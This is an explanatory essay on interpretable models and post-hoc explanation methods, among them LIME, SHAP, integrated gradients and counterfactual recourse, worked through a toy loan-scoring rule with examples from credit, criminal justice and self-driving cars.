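Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than black boxes explained afterwards. One reason is that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. If the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, nobody can tell which people those are.

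An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while using different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race and concluded that the score depended on race. The score might instead have depended on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

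COMPAS does not take account of how serious the current crime is, and a judge who could read the model would know to allow for that separately. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) that nobody can detect from the score.

The case for readable models would fail if they were much less accurate, since wrong decisions hurt people too. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data with meaningful inputs, such as income or number of arrests. She argues that limited data usually allow many different models to predict almost equally well, and that at least one of these is probably simple. A readable model also helps its builders fix the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm made at most a 1% difference,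 while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements.

### How much accuracy is lost?

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public challenge with about 10,000 applications for home equity loans. Entrants had to use 23 inputs from each application to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, they were supposed to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted the additive model that Chen and colleagues describe, and won a prize. The model had an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806, and Rudin reports that black boxes did no better. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's original entry, suggests that this was because each of the 23 inputs was already meaningful, and most algorithms perform about the same on such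 data.

On records from Broward County, Florida, the rule lists that Angelino and colleagues produced were also about as accurate as COMPAS, averaging 66.5% against 66.0%. But COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if published. The result is a good reason not to buy a secret score, but it is weak evidence about how rule lists compare with deep networks. The rule lists also matched random forests, which is a fairer test, though all of these methods were wrong about a third of the time.

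A small comparison by Koike (2026), in *BAM*, also mostly favours the readable models. On three yes-or-no tasks, an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular additive model that builds its curves from many small trees, did at least as well with pairwise terms as a deep network and XGBoost, a black box that adds up many decision trees. For predicting bicycle rentals, the typical error was 142 with a straight-line model, 100 with separate curves, 49 with pairwise terms and 41 with the best black box. Adding pairwise terms thus closed most of the gap between separate curves and the best black box.

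Larger benchmarks are less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on tabular data, which is arranged like a spreadsheet. It uses chess-style ratings, in which a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on 91% of datasets (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The ratings below come from *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 99 methods on 51 datasets. The last column shows how much the error would fall, on average, if the method in that row were replaced by the best method for each dataset.

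| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets | Error reduction still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17% |
| EBM (additive) | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 21% |
| Linear | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 34% |

Most decisions in credit and criminal justice involve classification, which means predicting a category, such as default or no default. On these tasks, boosted trees should beat the explainable boosting machine (EBM) about two times in three, but usually by a small margin, roughly as Rudin would predict.

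The top row is a tabular foundation model, a newer kind of competitor. It is a large network that has already trained on a great many tables and can make predictions on a new dataset without further training. In *TabArena*'s first leaderboard, in June 2025, the best method led boosted trees by only 37 points. By November 2026 the lead was 547. The top model should beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets. A 21% reduction in error would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.84, which a large lender would notice in its profits.

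The claim that readable models lose almost no accuracy was therefore closer to the truth in 2018 than it is now. It may become truer again, since researchers are trying to make foundation models readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one such model, GAMformer, which produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass.

These are averages, and a particular bank may find no gap on its own data. Rudin proposed that regulators ban black boxes for some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least make firms report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The reporting rule looks better given the newer results, because it would reveal the gap without assuming that it is zero. Some people would accept the black box if the gap were large. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*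 cites the view that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. The asthma case shows that accuracy on past records may not measure how well patients do.

### Readable models that are hard to read

An additive model with pairwise terms can be accurate but hard to follow. By default, the EBM software that Koike used allows five pairwise terms for every input, so a model with FICO's 23 inputs could have up to 115 heat maps as well as 23 curves. Koike also found that the curves can be too jagged to compare with what experts know. In an EBM that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, the curves for age and fare were irregular and showed no clear trend.

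Koike's alternative allows each pairwise term only a single smooth hill or valley. A version for the *Titanic* has just three terms, and for one passenger the sum is:

−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92

This corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of it comes from the term for age and class, which greatly lowers the predicted chance for adults in third class. On most of the six datasets, a larger version with 15 terms was about as accurate as additive models without pairwise terms. On bicycle rentals, it was much more accurate than those models. It was usually less accurate than the EBM with pairwise terms.

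Decision trees can also grow too large to follow, with hundreds or thousands of branching points. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and limited its ordinary decision trees to six questions in a row for this reason. In this comparison, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and short formulas discovered by search were best at predicting quantities. No method was reliably ahead for yes-or-no outcomes, so a lender would have to try several.

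The choice of model affects the reasons people get. If many different models are about equally accurate, as Rudin argues, two of them may refuse the same loan applicant for different reasons, or one may refuse and the other approve. A bank's explanation would be faithful to the model it used, but the applicant might fairly ask why the bank chose that model.

### Images and text

A self-driving car's camera produces millions of numbers, and a scorecard that gave points for the brightness of one pixel would be meaningless. Rudin accepts that short lists of inputs do not work here, and suggests networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, such a network might match the head to one stored example and the throat to another, then add up the similarities. So far these networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. People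 can see which parts the network matched, but not necessarily which features made them similar.

In a concept-based model, one network predicts which human-named concepts are present in an image, and a second, usually simple, model makes the decision from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. A user who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can correct it and get a new answer. A modular driving system works in much the same way when its planner acts on a description such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, walking left".

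An ordinary network identified about 82% of the birds. The concept-based model identified 80% when its two parts were trained together, but only 76% when they were trained separately. Part of the difference may come from leakage, where the concept predictions carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. For example, the first network might give a probability of 0.71 that the wing is red for one species and 0.74 for another. A person would read both as "probably red", but the second network can use the difference to tell the species apart. The stated reason would then be red wings, even though the answer depended on the small difference in probability. Correcting the concept to a plain "yes" might even make the answer worse.

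*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage, in which a concept's signal carries information beyond the concept itself. Allowing only yes or no to pass between the model's two parts reduces leakage but usually lowers accuracy. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) developed measures of leakage that predict how a model will respond when a user corrects its concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) added a training penalty for the extra information. Developers can now detect and reduce leakage, but someone still has to choose the concepts. If nobody thought to include "person pushing a bicycle", it cannot appear in the model's explanation.

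*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for text. A language model would read a benefit claimant's documents and fill in named facts such as employment status, income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how the facts affect each other's probabilities, would then work out whether the claimant is likely to be eligible. Experts would approve the diagram in advance, and a claimant could challenge a particular fact or link. Leonelli has not yet tested the design, and regards turning ordinary language into named facts as an unsolved problem. If the model misread a payslip, the decision would still be wrong, but the incorrect income would be visible.

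### Checking a model against written rules

Another approach keeps the black box and checks its output against rules that people wrote. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a checker for the letters that explain decisions about CalFresh, California's food aid programme. A language model translated the regulations into logical formulas, each linked to its source, and did the same for the reasons in each letter. A program called a solver then tested whether the regulations, the reasons and the facts of the case could all be true together.

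In one case, the county had stopped a single person's benefits because their income of $2,678.41 was above the $2,082 limit, so the letter passed the solver's check. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but left the reason the same, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the regulation involved.

They tested 50 cases in both forms, and the solver's verdict was right about 98% of the time. It was less accurate at identifying the relevant regulation, with scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect. Reversing the decision creates an obvious contradiction, and real letters are more likely to contain subtler mistakes. The checker tests whether the stated reason would legally justify the decision, so a letter could pass even if the agency had acted on a different reason.

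Safety rules can work in the same way, and can stop an action before it happens. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a minimum distance from the vehicle in front:

distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c

Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle in front, and ρ is the car's reaction time. The car might accelerate at up to a during that time and then brake at b or harder. The vehicle in front might brake as hard as c. If both are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a, b and c equal to 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 40 metres. A separate program can make the car brake when the gap is smaller than this, whatever a neural network outputs.

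An investigator could then explain the braking exactly, but not why the network's plan would have brought the car so close. The rule also relies on the car's estimates of where things are and how they are moving. In Tempe, a rule that used the Uber system's wrong predictions could have let the car continue until it was too late to stop.

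## How are explanations computed for a model that cannot be read?

A bank or carmaker can run its model as often as it likes even if no one can read it, and most post-hoc explanations depend on this. A program varies the input, records how the output changes, and reports the pattern in a form short enough for a person to use. The loan rule is a convenient test case because the program can treat it as a black box, using only its scores, while anyone who knows the formula can check the explanation.

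### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one output by imitating the black box on similar inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a document.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
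3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to these outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, with the closest copies counting most.

The simple model's weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the copies z. The black box's output for a copy is f(z), and the simple model's is g(z). The closeness weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of inputs g may use.

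Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with about 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. For one post, LIME showed that the program had relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host", a problem the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. It therefore cannot explain a decision that depends on the whole picture, such as labelling a photograph "retro" because it is sepia.

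LIME needs only the model's outputs. It shows which inputs the output responds to near a given case, but someone has to decide how far "near" extends. The refused applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 15 and one missed payment. Copies of the applicant with debts of 14, 15 and 16 score 26, 25 and 24, so the best-fitting line falls by 1 point for each extra €1,000 of debt. Copies with debts of 5, 15 and 25 score 45, 25 and 15, and the best-fitting line falls by 1.5 points. Both lines fit the rule's scores correctly, but the second is steeper because its copies are on both sides of the debt level at which the combined penalty begins.

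### Sharing out a shortfall

In another approach, the bank might compare the refused applicant, who has 25 points, with a reference applicant who has 65 points, an income of 50, a debt of 5 and no missed payment. It then has to divide the 40-point shortfall among the three inputs.

A program can do this by starting with the reference applicant and switching the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time. The score falls at each switch by an amount that depends on the order, because the rule takes off an extra 10 points when an applicant has both a missed payment and a debt above 10.

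| Order of switching | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payment | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Income, missed payment, debt | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| Debt, income, missed payment | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Debt, missed payment, income | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Missed payment, income, debt | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| Missed payment, debt, income | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| Average | −10 | −15 | −15 |

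In each order, the whole 10-point combined penalty goes to either debt or missed payment, whichever switches later. Each switches later in half of the orders, so each is assigned an average of 5 points from this penalty. The factors' average total contributions add up to the full shortfall of 40.

These averages are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. The general formula for the share φᵢ of input i is

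φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and ! means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The term v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For debt, the formula gives ⅓ × (−10) + ⅙ × (−10) + ⅙ × (−20) + ⅓ × (−20) = −15, as in the table.

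*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds the explanation method SHAP on Shapley values. It shows that no other way of dividing a model's output among its inputs meets three conditions together. The shares must sum to the output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. This is a strong argument for the averaging, but it does not settle what the comparison should be.

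SHAP usually compares against a population instead of one person, so v(S) becomes the average output when the inputs in S are fixed and the others vary as they do in the data. A common shortcut is to vary those other inputs independently of each other, which can create impossible combinations, such as a person who uses half of their credit limit but owes nothing.

The number of model runs is the other difficulty. With one reference applicant, three inputs need 2³ = 8 runs, but 20 inputs need about a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the work by fitting a weighted sum to a sample of the combinations, much as LIME does, but with closeness weights that make the answer approach the Shapley values:

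weight = (n − 1) / [ C × s × (n − s) ]

Here s is the number of inputs set to the applicant's values, and C is the number of ways to choose s inputs out of n. For the loan rule, all six mixed combinations get a weight of ⅓, and the fit reproduces −10, −15 and −15 exactly.

### Compared with whom?

Suppose the bank had picked a reference applicant with an income of 40 instead of 50. That person has 55 points, so the shortfall is 30. Debt and the missed payment still account for 15 points each, but income is no longer a reason, although neither the applicant nor the rule has changed. The reference serves the same role as the foil in Miller's account of everyday explanation, but the lender chooses it and the applicant may never learn who it was.

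*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, discusses several choices of reference profile. Lenders commonly use someone with close to the best possible value on every input, though the median might be more reasonable. From the applicant's point of view, the most favourable reference is the nearest profile that the bank would have approved, but this differs for each person, so it is harder to explain to customers.

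The choice of comparison applicants can affect an explanation more than errors in the model do. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) created artificial credit records from a known formula and trained a model on them. They explained the model's refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 others who had only just passed. Choosing those others for their similarity to the refused applicant, instead of at random, changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula changed it for about 7%.

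In one of their cases, the applicant had recently been more than 90 days late on an account and was using 53% of their credit limit. The random passers were also using 53% on average, so credit use contributed almost nothing and late payment was the leading reason. The similar passers had all been late with a payment at some point but were using only 27%, so credit use became the leading reason. Each explanation is accurate for the group it compares the applicant with. Sudjianto and Burakov selected this case because the change was unusually large.

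The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, also lets a lender compare the applicant with all applicants instead of those who only just passed, or use any method that gives substantially similar results. Two lenders with identical models could therefore lawfully give the same person different reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for a reference close to the threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should show where the applicant fell short. The reference applicant in Nair and colleagues' illustration is far from the threshold, with a 1.6% chance of default when the lender approves anyone up to 25%.

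### From shares to a refusal letter

To turn shares into stated reasons, a lender first combines inputs that mean much the same to a customer. Nair and colleagues demonstrate this with a ten-input neural network and simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. Two of the inputs count recent credit inquiries, which are requests by lenders to see the applicant's file. For one refused applicant, the count of inquiries over 12 months accounted for 31% of the gap in risk, while the count of card inquiries over 24 months accounted for only 6%. This is possibly because the two counts are so closely related that the network relied mainly on one of them.

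Nair and colleagues merged the ten inputs into five groups, after which length of credit history accounted for 59% of this applicant's gap and inquiries for 36%. The lender would rank the groups by their share of the gap, keep the top ones and translate them into standard phrases, such as "length of credit history" and "number of recent inquiries". If the lender automatically refuses anyone with, say, a bankruptcy, it must state that factor, and no calculation is needed.

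The translation loses some detail. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large share for a group such as card borrowing does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, which are quite different explanations to give a customer.

Splitting interactions can also leave out an important reason. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units, and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 units each to credit history and card use, so a letter with room for two reasons would mention late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the combination would remove 4 units, more than correcting either of the stated reasons. If the card figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the letter would give them no reason to check it.

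Ranking inputs by what each correction would achieve alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two faults is present, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither fault would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule that handles both cases. They think a lender should have to justify its ranking by the purposes of the notice, which include helping people find errors and improve their applications.

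### Heat maps

A list of shares for a million pixels would be too long to be useful, so programs display the shares as a heat map, with colours laid over the picture. The simplest kind uses gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Neural network software can compute it for every pixel at once because training relies on the same calculation.

Gradients can miss an input that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a tiny network with one input:

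f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If x is 2, a slight change in x does not change the output, so the gradient is zero and x gets no credit, even though it is the only input. The same may happen when a network's confidence that an image shows a pedestrian is already at its maximum, since brightening one pixel will not raise it.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a blank baseline, usually a black picture:

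share of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the output under study, such as the probability of a label. The brightness of pixel i is xᵢ in the real image x and x′ᵢ in the baseline x′. The number α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image), ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for pixel i, and the integral is the average gradient between the baseline and the real image. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. In the tiny network, as the input goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The input therefore gets 2 × ½ = 1, which is all the credit.

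As with Shapley values, the shares add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output, but the two methods can divide it differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that reaches 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path, while the Shapley method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also argued that a short list of reasonable requirements singles out integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples, and offers different lists that do single it out. The straight path is also a choice, since other paths from baseline to image keep the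 main properties, except possibly equal treatment of inputs that play identical roles, according to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025).

Integrated gradients require access to the network's internal calculations, which an outsider rarely has, and an output without sudden jumps. They would fail on the loan rule because its combined penalty is applied in a single step, which has no gradient. Between the reference applicant and the refused one, they would assign 10 points each to income, debt and the missed payment, and omit the combined penalty.

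Doctors could use such maps to see which parts of a scan a network relied on. Sundararajan and colleagues found that, in a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the credit fell on a few small areas that appeared to be lesions, especially their edges.

An engineer first has to choose which of the driving model's outputs to explain. For the same camera frame, a map for the braking command might highlight a pedestrian at the kerb, while a map for the steering angle highlights the lane markings. If the braking map instead highlights an advertising poster behind the pedestrian, the engineer has found a possible fault to test. The maps can be useful for an end-to-end driving model, which has no list of detected objects to consult, but they show only which parts of the image influenced the output. A bright patch over someone pushing a bicycle doesn't show whether the network treated them as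 a cyclist, a vehicle or a person about to cross.

The baseline can also make the map misleading. A completely black pixel in the real image matches a black baseline, so its share is always zero. A pedestrian in black clothes at night could be almost invisible on the map even if the network braked because of their silhouette.

### The smallest change that alters the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a different input that would have led to a different result, whereas an attribution divides the actual result among the inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people statements of this form: the score was p because certain inputs had these values, and if they had had these other values instead, with everything else the same, the score would have been p′. Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that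 the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, but they thought organisations should offer counterfactuals anyway. The Court of Justice later suggested something similar.

Ideally, the change is as small as possible. To find it, a program searches for the input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The distance between the two inputs is d, and λ is the weight on the gap between f(x′) and y′. The program keeps raising λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. In principle this needs only the model's outputs, though gradients make the search much faster.

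For the refused applicant, the target is 50 points.

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises from 40 to 65 | 50 | Approved |
| Debt falls from 15 to 0 | 50 | Approved |
| The missed payment is cleared | 45 | Refused |
| Debt falls to 10 and income rises to 50 | 50 | Approved |
| The missed payment is cleared and debt falls to 10 | 50 | Approved |

The missed payment was one of the two largest causes of the shortfall, but clearing it would not get the applicant a loan. Income contributed least to the shortfall, and nothing when the reference applicant had the same income, but a large enough rise in income would be enough on its own to get the loan. A letter that accurately lists the main causes can therefore lead an applicant to fix the wrong thing.

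Which change is smallest depends on how the bank compares €1,000 of income with €1,000 of debt. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing each change by the input's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of input k, is the median gap between people's values and the middle value. If it is 10 for income and 5 for debt, raising income to 65 gives a distance of 25/10 = 2.5, and clearing the debt gives 15/5 = 3. Changing both, to a debt of 10 and an income of 50, gives a distance of only 2, so the program would recommend that. If the MAD for debt were 20, clearing the debt would give the smallest distance, 0.75. For missed payments, the formula fails if more than half of applicants have none, because it would then divide by a MAD of zero.

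A poor measure of distance can produce absurd advice. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. With an ordinary squared distance, the advice for one student was to raise a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, although American averages normally go no higher than about 4. With the scaled distance, the advice was to keep the same grade average and get a higher exam score.

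For two students recorded as black, the closest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which was useful evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no influence.

The same search works less well on photographs, where it tends to find tiny changes to many pixels that people can barely see but that change the label. These are technically counterfactuals, but they explain nothing to a human reader. Replaying a crash with the pedestrian edited out works better because a person has chosen a meaningful change.

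### Advice a person can follow

Researchers use the word recourse for changes that a person could actually make to get a different decision. Many of the changes a program can test do not qualify. A refused loan applicant cannot become younger, or remove a missed payment from the record unless it was a mistake. The program can hold such inputs fixed during the search and change only income and debt. Even these may be connected in ways that the program does not account for. For instance, an applicant may have to borrow money to move to a city where they can earn more. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell deliberately left such connections out because an accurate causal model would be very difficult to build and to explain to a layperson.

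Under eligibility rules, a true reason for a refusal often doesn't help the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States with assets above $100,000 and a suitable home of its own. Either fact is enough for refusal, but a language model asked to explain the decision mentions only the assets. If the family spends its savings and applies again, the agency will refuse it because of the home.

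Arunkumar V examined seven sets of rules, three for American benefits and student aid and four for access to computer systems. A single reason is enough for recourse only if it shares an input with every other independent reason for refusal. In six of the seven sets, at least 95% of refusals with two or more reasons had no single reason that was enough. In the benefit and student aid rules, no change the applicant could reasonably make would reverse 45% to 86% of these refusals. The percentages count possible combinations of circumstances, not real applicants, but they suggest that an agency should list every reason for refusal and tell applicants when no change would help.

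Advice can also become invalid when the model changes. Suppose the refused applicant clears the whole debt, as the bank suggested, and comes back a year later with exactly 50 points. If the bank has meanwhile retrained its model and now deducts 15 points for a missed payment, the new score is 45 and the bank refuses the loan again. The closest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to such updates because it takes the applicant only just past the threshold. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) treats keeping advice valid after an update as a separate problem from finding the closest change.

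This can happen even without new data. As Rudin argued, many models may fit the same data almost equally well. Advice that works for one of them can fail for another, so *ElliCE* (2026) searches for a change that would succeed under all the models in an approximation of that group. If a 10-point and a 15-point deduction were equally well supported, safe advice to the refused applicant would be to clear the debt and raise their income to 45, which gives 55 points under the current rule and 50 under the harsher one.

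The applicant then has to find another €5,000 of income because the bank is unsure which model is right. The bank could take on that risk instead by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, much as the Path to Apple Card programme guaranteed approval to people who completed its steps.

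## How far can computed explanations be trusted?

A deep network has no readable formula to check an explanation against, so researchers test explanation methods indirectly. They usually change something that should matter and check whether the explanation changes with it.

### Heat maps of scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and compared each new heat map with the original. Randomising the weights destroys everything the network has learned, so its heat map should then look very different.

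Plain gradients passed the test, and so did GradCAM, which builds its map from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradients, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a network. A neat outline of a bird seems to justify the label "bird", regardless of what the network has learned.

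In the integrated gradients map, the bird's shape remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the label broke down almost at once. An engineer who only glanced at the map could have missed this.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a network could only memorise the labels. For a handwritten digit, guided backpropagation still marked most of the pen strokes as important.

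Later work qualified these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that scrambling the weights changed the explanations from every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result depends on the task. It used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test by highlighting that object.

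The original test has since become a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new image classifier, whose maps changed considerably, as they should. Passing shows only that a map depends on what the network has learned. The map could still misrepresent how the learned weights affect the classifier's decision.

### Methods that disagree

Two methods can also give different reasons for the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

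The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network with seven inputs about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. Agreement on photographs depended on whether methods were compared by patch or by pixel. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both divided the picture into patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

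In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons people gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Fourteen participants said they had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two tried to measure faithfulness.

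Shapley values and integrated gradients divided the refused loan applicant's shortfall differently only because they treat the combined penalty differently, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. But an applicant who receives just one explanation cannot know that another method would have given a different one.

### Small changes in the input or the model

Explanations can also be unstable. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this, including a 2019 paper by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, which showed that tiny changes to a picture could greatly alter its heat map while the label stayed the same. LIME can also give different explanations in two runs on the same applicant because it makes its altered copies at random.

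Some explanation methods still rate poorly for stability. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) reviewed the literature on ten methods and scored them from 1 to 5. LIME and three methods that search for short rules or small changes to the input got 1 for stability, while SHAP got 4.

However, some instability in an explanation accurately reflects the decision rule. Suppose an applicant with an income of 40 and one missed payment owes exactly €10,000. Debt accounts for 5 points of the applicant's shortfall against the earlier reference applicant, who has 65 points. If the applicant owes €10 more, the combined penalty applies and debt accounts for about 10 points. The explanation changes abruptly because the rule does, so a smoother explanation would be less faithful.

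Retraining a model can also change the reasons given for its decisions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, compared a linear model and a random forest that agreed on 94% of predictions in a diabetes dataset. Even when both models made the same prediction for a patient, SHAP could explain it quite differently for each model.

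*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that when inputs are closely correlated, no complete ranking of their importance can be faithful to every equally accurate model and also stay the same across those models. Suppose a bank's models use income and savings, which carry nearly the same information. One model may rely more on income, and another, equally accurate, may rely more on savings. A faithful ranking changes when the bank switches between them. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models, unless it places neither input above the other. The proof is four lines long, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. The paper also offers a template for disclosing this instability to people who receive an explanation.

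### Tests that measure different things

Better tests ought to show which explanation to believe, but researchers have several tests, which can give different verdicts. Shanklin and colleagues discuss three:

- Infidelity measures how badly the shares predict what happens when someone changes the inputs.
- Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when someone removes the stated reasons.
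- Sufficiency measures how close the output stays to the original when someone keeps only the stated reasons.

The last two already differ on the loan rule. Removing an input here means setting it to the reference applicant's value. Suppose the bank may give only one reason for the refused applicant's 25 points.

| Stated reason | Score if only this input is removed | Score if only this input is kept |
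|---|---|---|
| Income | 35 | 55 |
| Debt | 45 | 55 |
| Missed payment | 45 | 55 |

Income is the worst of the three reasons by comprehensiveness, because removing it raises the score by 10 points, while removing either of the others raises it by 20. The three tie on sufficiency, because keeping any one of them alone leaves the score 30 points too high.

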